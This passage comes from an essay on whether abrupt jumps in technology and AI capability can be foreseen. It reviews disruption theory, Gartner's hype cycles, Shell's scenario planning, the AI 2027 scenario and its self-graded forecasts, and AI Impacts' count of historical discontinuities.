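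Sood and Tellis then tested a simpler version of the model by leaving out one technology at a time, fitting the model to the other 35 and predicting what the missing one would do. With only the information available at launch, the results were:

| | Overtaking the leading technology | Toppling the leading firm |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happened | 20 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 63% |
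| False alarm rate | 37% | 29% |
| Warnings that were correct | 15 of 21 | 5 of 13 |
| Average timing error | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |

This is clearly better than Christensen's profile on its own. Five correct warnings out of 13 would be worth having if each warning led only to a closer look. Oddly, the hit rates fell to 55% and 49% when the researchers updated the predictions every year with new data, but the false alarm rate for overtaking the leading technology also fell, to 15%.

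Real forecasters would probably do worse, because the test used information they wouldn't have. The model could learn from technologies that appeared decades after the one it was predicting. Sood and Tellis also set the warning threshold to balance misses against false alarms, which nobody can do without knowing the outcomes.

The risk of being toppled peaked roughly ten years after the risk of being overtaken in performance. This delay may be the most useful result for a company, since a firm that simply compares its technology with newer ones could have about a decade to respond. It doesn't help anyone trying to anticipate a jump in AI capability, because they need to predict the overtaking itself.

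Christensen's supporters can reasonably object that this study would count the successive sizes of disk drive, on which he based the theory, as a single technology. Sood and Tellis also say that they did not test changes in design or business model. But King reports that other researchers re-examined disk drives and found evidence against the theory's basic predictions. An expert in the 2015 survey thought that one manufacturer, Seagate, did overlook the 3.5-inch drive and lost its lead for a while, but that Seagate and its competitors responded well most of the time.

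### Forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome

In 2007 Christensen used his theory to predict that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone. The iPhone was a better product for people who already bought phones, so he expected the established phone makers to be highly motivated to beat it. According to King, Christensen later decided that the iPhone was disruptive, but to personal computers. That may well be a good description, but it came too late to help a phone maker in 2007. A new AI model that arrives with a jump in capability would resemble the iPhone much more than a small disk drive.

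Christensen also co-wrote a teaching case about a start-up that planned to make a very thin camera. Its managers hoped that large camera makers would ignore such a disruptive product. Instead, an established competitor noticed it, launched a better one and drove the start-up out of the market.

The tests of disruption theory that come closest to a proper experiment began at Intel, where an employee, Thomas Thurston, used the theory to predict from business plans which of the company's new ventures would survive. Michael Raynor described this work in his 2011 book *The Innovator's Manifesto*, along with experiments from which he concluded that business students made better predictions about ventures after learning the theory. King mentions the Intel work only in a note, where he suggests it might support the narrower claim that firms are better at improving what they already do.

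Most new ventures fail, so the share of correct predictions is a poor measure here too. The useful figures are the share of survivors that the theory correctly predicted and the number of failures it wrongly predicted would survive. Even excellent results would show only that the theory can be used to judge a venture from its business plan. A firm worried about being disrupted needs to find the dangerous venture among all those outside the firm, usually without seeing any business plans.

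Kodak's story suggests that seeing the threat may not be enough either, because a company can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Christensen worked with Kodak on its response to digital photography and praised how the company carried it out. For a time Kodak was the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market. But digital cameras earned thin margins and their owners didn't buy film, and Kodak eventually went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm also made some digital cameras, but put much more effort into using its chemical expertise in other products, such as coatings for flat-panel displays.

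### How analysts fill in a hype cycle or a radar

Managers using disruption theory have to find the candidates themselves, whereas Gartner's analysts do the searching for them. According to the technology writer David Gerard, Gartner's Jackie Fenn based the first hype cycle, in 1995, on a magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful to an IT department, but he didn't assume that every technology would recover from the disappointment that followed.

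According to Linden and Fenn's *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003), Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by consensus. They rely mostly on the amount of hype early in the cycle and more on performance and adoption later, so height on the chart doesn't measure the same thing throughout. A technology reaches the final plateau when roughly 30% of its intended users have adopted it or are doing so. The same technology can also be at different points on different charts. In 2003, for instance, speech recognition was further along in call centres than on desktop computers.

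Linden and Fenn write that a normal technology takes five to eight years to pass through the whole cycle, a slow one takes one or two decades, and a fast one takes two to four years. Fast technologies can skip the peak and the disappointment, as text messaging did. Linden and Fenn concede that the most extreme of these are "difficult to detect in advance", which makes the chart much less useful as a warning of abrupt change.

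Gartner's own aims for the chart are more modest. Linden and Fenn present it as a snapshot that should stop companies from buying a technology because everyone is talking about it, or ignoring one because it has gone out of fashion. They call it an educational tool and recommend technology radars or scorecards for setting a company's priorities, because these explicitly rate opportunities against each other. Gartner still describes the chart similarly, as a way for clients to judge whether to adopt a technology early or wait.

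At Thoughtworks, consultants nominate tools and techniques for the radar, mostly ones they have come across in client work. A group of senior technologists meets about twice a year to debate the nominations and decide which ring each belongs in. Items usually drop off after an edition or two to make room for others, so a technology that has disappeared hasn't necessarily failed. The advice is practical because the people giving it have used the software, but for the same reason it is little help with an AI system that a laboratory has yet to release. Nobody seems to have scored the old radars the way several people have scored Gartner's charts.

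### What became of the technologies on Gartner's charts

Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, couldn't find a retrospective of Gartner's hype cycle, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). He used Gartner's best-known chart, the one for emerging technologies. The first edition, from 1995, had mixed results. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped remarking on it, "emergent computing" vanished, and speech recognition looked nearly mature but needed decades more work.

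Mullany reviewed more than 200 technologies from the charts of 2000 to 2016, and Wang summarises Mullany's findings in *Pitfalls in Technological Predictions*. Only four major technologies (cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink) went through the full cycle of rise, fall and recovery. About 50 appeared in a single year and never came back. Icon Ventures says the predictions did "not that well".

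Some of the 50 technologies that vanished from the chart weren't false alarms. Podcasts, on the chart in 2005, and the web standard HTML5, on it in 2012, are both still in wide use. Other technologies stayed on the chart without getting any closer. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) quotes Mullany's example of quantum computing. Gartner considered it more than a decade away in 2000, and Mullany thought it was probably still that far off.

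The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that reach the trough of disappointment never recover. If so, a reader who expected every technology in the trough to recover, as the curve implies, would be wrong about most of them.

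However, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five stages of the hype cycle. The disagreement may come from how each researcher handled technologies that dropped off the charts. Any technology that stays on Gartner's chart has to be placed somewhere on the curve, so researchers who look mainly at long-lasting entries will tend to find that they followed it. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies.

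The two retrospectives disagree about individual technologies. Mullany counted cloud computing as one of his four complete cycles, whereas The Economist used it as an example of a technology that rose steadily with no boom or bust. The vertical axis has no units, so neither is obviously wrong, and "a fifth" is a rough estimate.

Mullany also looked for important technologies that the main chart had missed or included too late. Wang's summary lists open-source software, two tools for handling very large amounts of data (Hadoop and NoSQL databases), and x86, the family of processor designs used in most personal computers and servers. Mullany's concern with x86 was its use for running several virtual machines on one physical computer. Gerard notes that smartphones first appeared on the chart in 2006, a year before the iPhone, already on the slope towards routine use and without ever having been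 at the peak.

Gartner's analysts knew about some of these technologies but did not choose them for the main chart. ZSR Library's *Gartner hype cycle report looks at cloud computing* (2009) describes a specialised chart on which virtualization was well on the way to routine use. Gartner (2017) names Hadoop and non-relational databases among recent additions to its chart for data management.

That defence makes the warnings harder to use. Gartner (2016) said its full set of hype cycles that year covered more than 2,000 technologies. If a mention on any of those charts counts as a warning, Gartner missed very little, but a company would have had to worry about all of them. The main chart, with a few dozen technologies, is short enough to act on, but it left out Hadoop.

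Gartner's most famous success came in 1999, when Alexander Drobik, an analyst in its London office, used the hype cycle to argue that the internet bubble would burst before 2001. He also expected solid online businesses to emerge after 2003. According to Wang, it took him months to persuade his colleagues, and Gartner published the report on 9 November. The stock market crashed four months later. Drobik had noticed that people expected far more than the technology could deliver, which is the kind of mistake the hype cycle was designed to expose. When capability jumps suddenly, people have made the opposite mistake and expected too little.

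### Where AI appeared on the charts

In 2003 Linden and Fenn put artificial intelligence among the slow technologies, with a science-fiction appeal far ahead of what it could do. They also called it a "phoenix" because it went through repeated rounds of enthusiasm and disappointment. That was a fair summary of its history, but AI's movements on the main chart in the following years gave little sign that large language models were coming.

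In 2018, Gartner put artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, near the start of the curve on its main chart, more than ten years from routine use. The 2019 chart omitted it but included generative adversarial networks, an early method for producing realistic images.

BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) recounts that generative AI first appeared on Gartner's Hype Cycle in 2020. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, the language model that first showed many people how well a computer could write. Generative AI was still in the opening phase of the curve in 2021. It was missing in 2022, even though image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E were attracting a lot of attention. Gartner did include the metaverse and NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership, that year.

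None of these five editions listed large language models by name. The closest entry was "foundation models" in 2022, a category that includes them, so the 2022 chart did not miss them completely.

Anyone who read the 2020 chart had more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and hundreds of millions of people started using generative AI. That is a respectable lead time for a company planning its response to a new product. But generative AI was one of dozens of entries, the chart didn't mark it as more important than the others, and Gartner removed it about three months before ChatGPT came out. The 2020 entry also came too late to warn of a gain in capability, because GPT-3 was already available.

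Generative AI returned to the chart in 2023, close to the peak. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) announced that it had passed the peak, as businesses turned from excitement about the models to finding profitable uses for them. The trough comes next on the curve, so someone using the chart as a guide to AI capability would have expected a lull. Instead, within weeks OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the faster growth in Epoch AI's index began.

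Gartner never claimed to measure capability, and it may have been right about the mood among its clients, but usage didn't follow the curve closely. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a dip in traffic to AI websites in 2023, which researchers suspected was partly due to university holidays. Traffic recovered after AI companies released better models and new features. A capability gain can therefore restart the excitement, and the curve can't show when the next gain will come.

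Gartner's 2024 announcement also covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran said that laboratories were releasing agents rapidly but that their development would be "a gradual process". The latest AI hype cycle, described in October (Gartner, 2026), suggests that this was about right for adoption. Only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, although more than 60% expect to within two years, and Gartner predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Capability has grown much less gradually, as the rise in METR's time horizons during 2026 showed.

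Gartner gave the 2026 edition the headline "Control Ahead of Capability". It emphasises tools for monitoring and governing AI systems and limiting their cost, and it singles out "AI observability", software that can detect plausible but incorrect output. This is sensible advice for a company that has already bought an AI system. It would also be useful after a capability jump, when many organisations would be running systems more powerful than the ones they had tested. But Gartner's analysts based these priorities on the problems their clients were having, which could only involve models that laboratories had already released.

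## Does scenario planning prepare organisations for abrupt change?

Growth curves and technology charts help a company only if its forecasters pick the right technology and get the date roughly right. Scenario planners assume they will probably get both wrong, so they try to familiarise managers with several futures to make the one that arrives less of a shock. The oil company Shell made the method famous, and supporters of scenario planning still rely heavily on Shell's experience in the 1970s.

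### How Shell's planners worked

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed steady growth. Shell's long-range studies soon suggested that this growth couldn't last, and a small team at head office looked for another way to plan. Its best-known member, the economist Pierre Wack, described the method in *Scenarios* (1985), a Harvard Business Review article.

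The planners began by separating what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. Wack compares this to hearing that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges. The water is then sure to reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad a few days later. In the oil market, demand was growing fast, American production had peaked, and only the Middle East could fill the gap. Yet Saudi Arabia would soon earn more from oil than it could usefully spend, while Indonesia, which needed the money, had much less oil. The countries with the most oil would therefore do better to leave some of it in the ground. Wack's team concluded that producers would limit output and prices would rise sharply.

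It was still uncertain when this would happen, how far prices would rise and how governments would react. The team settled on these questions only after a false start. In 1971 they had written four scenarios by varying obvious unknowns, such as economic growth and the taxes that producing countries charged. The scenarios were consistent, but Shell's managers couldn't see what to do with them.

In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when an important price agreement was due for renegotiation, and the scenarios differed in whether companies, governments or nobody dealt with the shortage. In the second, the world found enough oil. The planners wrote this family mainly to show managers how much they were taking for granted. One of its scenarios needed three "miracles": huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers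 willing to keep pumping oil even when it earned them more than they could spend, and no wars or accidents while there was no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30% in each region. If there were four independent regions, the chance of success in all of them would be less than 1%.

Shell then asked its larger operating companies to test their strategies against some of these futures. In 1973 the planners added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. These let managers estimate how much they would regret preparing for a shock that didn't arrive when expected. Many planners now also list early signs of each scenario, so that managers can tell which one is happening, but Wack says little about this step.

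Wack was disappointed that, by his estimate, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the 1972 presentations. He concluded that a planner's real job was to change how managers pictured the world.

### What the planners got right about 1973

Arab producers imposed an oil embargo in October 1973, and the price of crude rose from $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks (Vecchiato, 2019, *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*). Wack's team had correctly forecast the direction of the price change and its underlying cause. Their date was wrong by two years, a small error for a forecast of this kind.

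Shell's planners greatly underestimated how far the price of oil would rise. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) quotes their planning documents. In January 1971 they could not imagine oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. In January 1973 their most alarming scenario, "Energy Crisis", had a price of $6.15, a rise less than half as large as the one that followed. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, recalls that, based on his knowledge of the Middle East, he told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12, though he wrote this down fifty years later.

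Some of the story may also date from after the embargo. Wack describes his 1973 scenarios as "the Rapids", with Shell as a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. Jefferson says the label was introduced in a planning book of October 1974, a year after the embargo began. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archive, says the Rapids work started in 1971. The planners certainly gave the warning itself before the embargo. In May 1973 they issued a 38-page paper on the threat to industrialised countries, in which they admitted to making "an extreme assumption".

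Other companies besides Shell warned governments about shortages, as Turnbull notes in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022). Angela Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Roland Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario programme. They admire the programme, but write in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies.

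Shell might still have made better use of what it knew. Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars", because the company sold refineries and other installations or chose not to replace them. This is plausible, because Jefferson remembers the scenarios mostly as a way of talking colleagues out of bad investments. When chemical orders picked up in the mid-1970s, for example, he persuaded Shell's chemicals planners that customers were only restocking and that a major expansion would be a mistake.

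However, we can't credit the scenarios with billions without knowing what Shell would have done otherwise. Vecchiato mentions a gas plant in Brunei among the investments that helped Shell recover quickly, but the plant opened in 1972, so Shell must have decided to build it well before Wack's September presentation. Any estimate of the scenarios' value should also include losses. The early scenarios gave nuclear power a large role, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor business. It sold its share back in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Turnbull reports that the historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all, but Turnbull concluded from Wack's papers that they did.

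### Which later shocks did Shell miss?

The magazine strategy+business credits Shell's scenarios with advance warning of the 1973 crisis, the larger price shock of 1979, the collapse of the oil market in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Jefferson's account is less flattering. In March 1976 he came to think that opposition would eventually bring down the Shah of Iran, but only one member of the scenario team agreed. One of Shell's three scenarios for 1977 was "Carter Miracle", in which the American president's moral leadership restores confidence. Shell's June 1978 planning book did include a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, a few months before the Shah fell. Jefferson thinks that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland paid too little attention to the danger and then prepared too late for the fall in prices that followed.

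Yet Jefferson had by then moved to Shell's European organisation, where in November 1979 he issued a scenario called "Hard Times". It described a sharp rise in oil prices followed by a fall, which is roughly what happened over the next seven years. So whether Shell foresaw the collapse depends on whose scenario we count.

Wilkinson and Kupers count 34 rounds of global and energy scenarios and updates between 1971 and 2013. If each round had only two stories, there would be 68, not counting the many written for single countries or projects. With that many, we would expect to find at least one that resembled a given shock in hindsight. The same problem applies to Gartner's 2,000 technologies.

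Scenario planning still missed some shocks. Wilkinson and Kupers name three that didn't fit the energy model behind the 2007 scenarios: the 2008 financial crisis, the American shale gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

### Experiments on scenario planning

One company's history can't settle whether scenario planning works, but researchers can test how it affects people's judgement. Overconfidence matters because managers who are too sure of one future won't prepare for others. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that MBA students gave wider ranges for forecasts such as a firm's profit margin or market share after working through scenarios. Three years later Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite when they asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Those who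 had used scenarios were more confident than a control group.

Schoemaker had no control group, but his students probably knew more about their subjects. A wider range is an improvement only if the true value falls inside it more often, and nobody can check that for Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts until the 2040s.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, so this may only show that they felt better about them.

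In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a more worrying effect. When experts spelled out the ways something could happen, such as Quebec leaving Canada, they came to think it more likely. Suppose an expert gives a country a 30% chance of breaking up and a 70% chance of staying together. The expert then imagines three separate routes to a break-up and finds each believable enough to give it 20%. The break-up now has a 60% chance, and if the chance of staying together is still 70%, the total is 130%. Tetlock's experts sometimes produced totals above 100% in this way, and the open-minded ones, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to it.

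A detailed story feels more plausible than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. For rare events like capability jumps, a team that raises its estimate from 1% to 10% after working through a vivid scenario will produce many more false alarms. But a team that had never considered the possibility may need such a scenario to take it seriously.

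#### Field tests with transport experts

The most realistic experiments used working professionals. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three workshops at American transport agencies. Company executives and government planners judged proposed roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon, before and after using scenarios.

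Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. In the second workshop, they changed 198 of their 285 judgements, but their average confidence only went from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty.

The effect of a single scenario was easier to see. The researchers randomly assigned experts within each type of organisation to one future, and each expert spent a morning on it. In the second workshop, 71% of judgements had changed by lunchtime. When experts changed their minds about investments that their group considered useful in its scenario, they became more favourable in 39 of 62 cases. For investments that looked wasteful, they became less favourable in 48 of 70. Part of this may be a wish to be consistent, because the same people had just voted on what was useful. Still, a different assignment would probably have pushed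 some of their advice the other way. Experts who started out certain changed only 37% of their judgements, although they had the most to gain from having their assumptions challenged.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 types of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible option, funding specific projects straight away, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts saw several scenarios. Support for a much more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. This is encouraging, since flexibility helps with shocks that nobody has thought of. But there was no control group, and the questionnaire identified the flexible options, which may have hinted at the expected answer.

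### Do firms that use scenarios perform better?

Phadnis and colleagues found only one field study of firms' results, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001). In that study, firms that used scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits and returns on capital. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by Rohrbeck and Schwarz, who concluded that foresight work helps firms notice and interpret change.

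Neither result shows that scenarios caused the success. Strong firms can more easily afford planners, so scenario planning could look like a good investment even if it had no effect. For example, if 40 of 100 strong firms and 20 of 100 weak ones used scenarios, two-thirds of the users would be strong firms, against 43% of the non-users. Surveys have a further problem because managers are often judging programmes they chose to pay for.

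### "We're not forecasters"

Scenario planners usually answer that critics are judging scenarios by the wrong standard. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) says that scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences". When colleagues congratulated Shell's team on having predicted high oil prices, one member replied that they were personal trainers, not forecasters. Arie de Geus, another Shell planner, thought that people notice a signal only if it fits a future they have already imagined, and that scenarios give managers more such futures.

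There is some evidence that scenario planning helps organisations prepare for abrupt change. Shell's planners did not forecast the financial crisis, but in 2007 they had used their model to study a deep recession, and they gave executives recession scenarios within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Vecchiato's study of Shell's gas and oil project on the Russian island of Sakhalin found that the company's scenarios missed several major events, but one described a more interventionist government under Vladimir Putin. In 2003, before starting the project's expensive second phase, Shell's managers asked for and received a letter promising that Russia would honour their contract. Shell later brought in the state company Gazprom as a partner, and in 2009 Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia. The study ends in 2016, however, and in 2022, after Russia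 invaded Ukraine, Shell announced that it was leaving the project.

A laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, comes closer to a proper test. Participants played many rounds of a business simulation in which they had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Those who analysed several scenarios were more likely to switch because they came to believe in a new strategy. However, the benefit depended on how well they had been doing before.

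A stronger test would randomly assign half of a group of similar business units to scenario planning and have the rest spend the same hours on ordinary planning. Researchers would then wait for, or stage, a shock that appeared in none of the scenarios, and record how long each unit took to notice it and change its plans, and what the delay cost. They would also need to count what the scenario group spent preparing for shocks that never came. If that group still did better after this spending was subtracted, scenario planning would have helped even though the scenarios were wrong.

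Until someone runs such a test, the defence is reasonable, but people often apply it inconsistently. A company that cites 1973 to promote its scenarios is treating them as predictions, and should count 1979 as well.

### AI scenarios that can and can't fail

Governments have mostly followed Shell's example when writing scenarios about AI. In October 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, without giving any of them a probability. They ranged from "AI Disappoints", in which AI systems improve only a little and businesses struggle to use them, to "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which a large laboratory is about to launch a system it calls artificial general intelligence. In another, highly capable but unpredictable models become freely available in the late 2020s. The range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit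 within it, including a sudden gain in capability.

The British planners' scenario "AI Disappoints" already looks wrong about capability, given how far METR's time horizons have risen. It looks more accurate about businesses, since Gartner found that few organisations had deployed AI agents. The planners had linked the two, which made the scenario coherent but not very accurate.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, is much easier to score because it gives dates and numbers. It tells a detailed story about a fictional company that builds AI to speed up its own AI research. In 2027 the AI takes over all of the company's programming, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. The abrupt change is in the growth rate, as each generation of AI helps researchers build the next one faster.

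*AI 2027* uses scenarios in a way that Shell's planners would have found odd. Its two endings separate only after AI has already taken over much of the research, and it has no equivalent of the phantom scenarios, in which the same events happen five or fifteen years later. If readers react as the transport experts did to a single scenario, many will have shifted their expectations towards this future simply because it was the one they read about.

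The advantage of the AI 2027 scenario is that its predictions could be tested. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but progress was surprisingly slow. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was zero to two months. Most of their descriptions held up, including agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, although they admitted that some of these had been easy to predict.

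The 65% figure depends on the averaging method, which first averaged within categories such as computing power and benchmark scores. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which had evidently kept closer to the predicted pace. This would probably not have surprised Wack. Companies order chips and start data centres long before they use them, so computing power over the next year or so is a bit like rain that has already fallen. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is least certain about how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce.

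One grade may also have been too harsh. According to a reply from the AI Futures Project (2026), the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025, because METR hadn't yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. AI did become more helpful during the year, but from a lower starting point than they had assumed.

The authors then used the grade to revise their dates. They had originally put the start of the takeoff in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, the same progress takes about 32 months, which moves the start to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they revised the takeoff period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Their personal forecasts had also moved later during 2025. By February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's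 median for fully automated programming was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Later events have partly reversed this picture. METR's time horizons rose much faster during 2026 than their original trend, which matches the acceleration in the story, at least for software. But the story also depends on AI that can do research well. The evaluations that models designed for METR were useless, which suggests that AI can't yet do all of that work.

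Stretching the timetable by a constant factor is also questionable, because the story's central claim is that progress will change pace. Someone who expected steady improvement would have made similar predictions for 2025, so the accuracy of the story's predictions for that year is weak evidence of whether progress will suddenly accelerate in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo seem to accept this. They listed the measurements they would follow during 2026, but guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident that a takeoff would or wouldn't begin in 2027.

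## How often has technology jumped, and could the jumps have been foreseen?

In April 2020, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, finished the main part of a study for AI Impacts on how often technology has leapt ahead of its past trend. The study gives a rough base rate for capability jumps, and its case histories let us ask what an observer could have known beforehand.

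### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The researchers began by collecting examples of abrupt progress. They asked Facebook and Quora users, searched online for steep-looking graphs and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered between $50 and $500 for a strong historical case. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports about 90 suggestions in total. The researchers didn't finish investigating around 50 of them, often because they couldn't find data.

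For each remaining case, the researchers needed something to measure. The cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, might have caused a jump in the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, or in the cost of cleaning it. They skipped measures that nobody cares about and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, including building heights and deaths from syphilis.

They then had to decide what the past trend was at each point. They assumed linear growth (a fixed amount each year) or exponential growth (a fixed percentage), unless the data clearly followed another shape. They took the average rate between an early data point and the latest one, without fitting a line through all the points in between. If progress sped up, they started a new trend only after two fast data points in a row. The size of a jump is then

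$$\frac{y_1 - y_0}{a} - t \ \text{ (linear)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\ln(y_1/y_0)}{r} - t \ \text{ (exponential)}$$

where $y_0$ is the previous record, $y_1$ the new one, $t$ the number of years between them, $a$ the old yearly gain and $r$ the old yearly growth rate. Because of the $-t$, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once has not jumped. An ordinary step after a long plateau, of the kind that Step And Wait predicts, may therefore not count.

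AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years "large". A researcher then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier data. When the earlier data are noisy or sparse, the trend line is largely a guess, so a new point far above it may not be very surprising.

### A worked example: explosives

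Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness, which is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the relative effectiveness of the best explosives rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. In 1945 the atomic bomb Fat Man reached about 4,500.

If the old trend was exponential, its growth rate and the size of the jump were

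$$r = \frac{\ln(2/0.5)}{1000} \approx 0.0014 \text{ a year} \qquad \frac{\ln(4500/2)}{r} \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}$$

Explosives had gained 1.5 units in a thousand years. If that progress was linear, the rate was 0.0015 units a year, and the extra 4,498 units represent about 3 million years of progress. Only a few years had passed since the last chemical record, so subtracting $t$ barely changes either figure.

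AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* assumes exponential growth and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The difference from 5,600 probably comes from rounding. The AI Impacts data run from gunpowder, around the year 800, to 1942, a period of 1,142 years. Grace notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that nobody by 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. If the best chemical explosive was 1.8 times as effective as TNT, for example, the formula gives almost exactly 7,000 years.

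The linear and exponential answers differ by a factor of about 500, but nuclear weapons were a huge jump by either measure. The choice between the two matters much more for smaller jumps and for trends whose shape is unclear, so AI Impacts added the test of robustness.

### How common were the jumps?

The study found ten events that produced large, robust jumps:

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
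|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
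| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Five of these jumps were robust but amounted to less than 100 years of progress, and the other 48 were departures from trends too unclear to support firm conclusions.

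Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The average rate was one such jump per thousand years of data, or 0.1% a year, so an organisation following 100 similar measures would see roughly one a decade. That average weights short and long records equally. AI Impacts reports a lower rate of about 0.02% a year when all the years of data are pooled, mostly because the few very long trends then count for more.

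Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, or about one in 70. This figure is more useful to someone who hears that a new record is coming and wonders how big it will be. Though rare, these jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

### When a faster technology finally covers the distance

Four of the ten jumps were faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic. In each case, engineers had a technology that was faster than the existing one, or improving more quickly, but it couldn't yet cover the distance.

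The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then improved much faster than ships, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record because no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a converted bomber in about 16 hours, travelling about four times as fast as the best liner. The record therefore rose in one step to reflect 16 years of improvement in aircraft speed.

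No one could have foreseen this jump from the record for crossing the ocean. But someone who plotted the range of aeroplanes could have estimated when they would be able to cross, and a plot of their speed would have shown roughly how large the jump would be. The *Daily Mail* had also offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight, and several teams were preparing to compete for it. The date was harder to predict because the First World War had suspended the contest.

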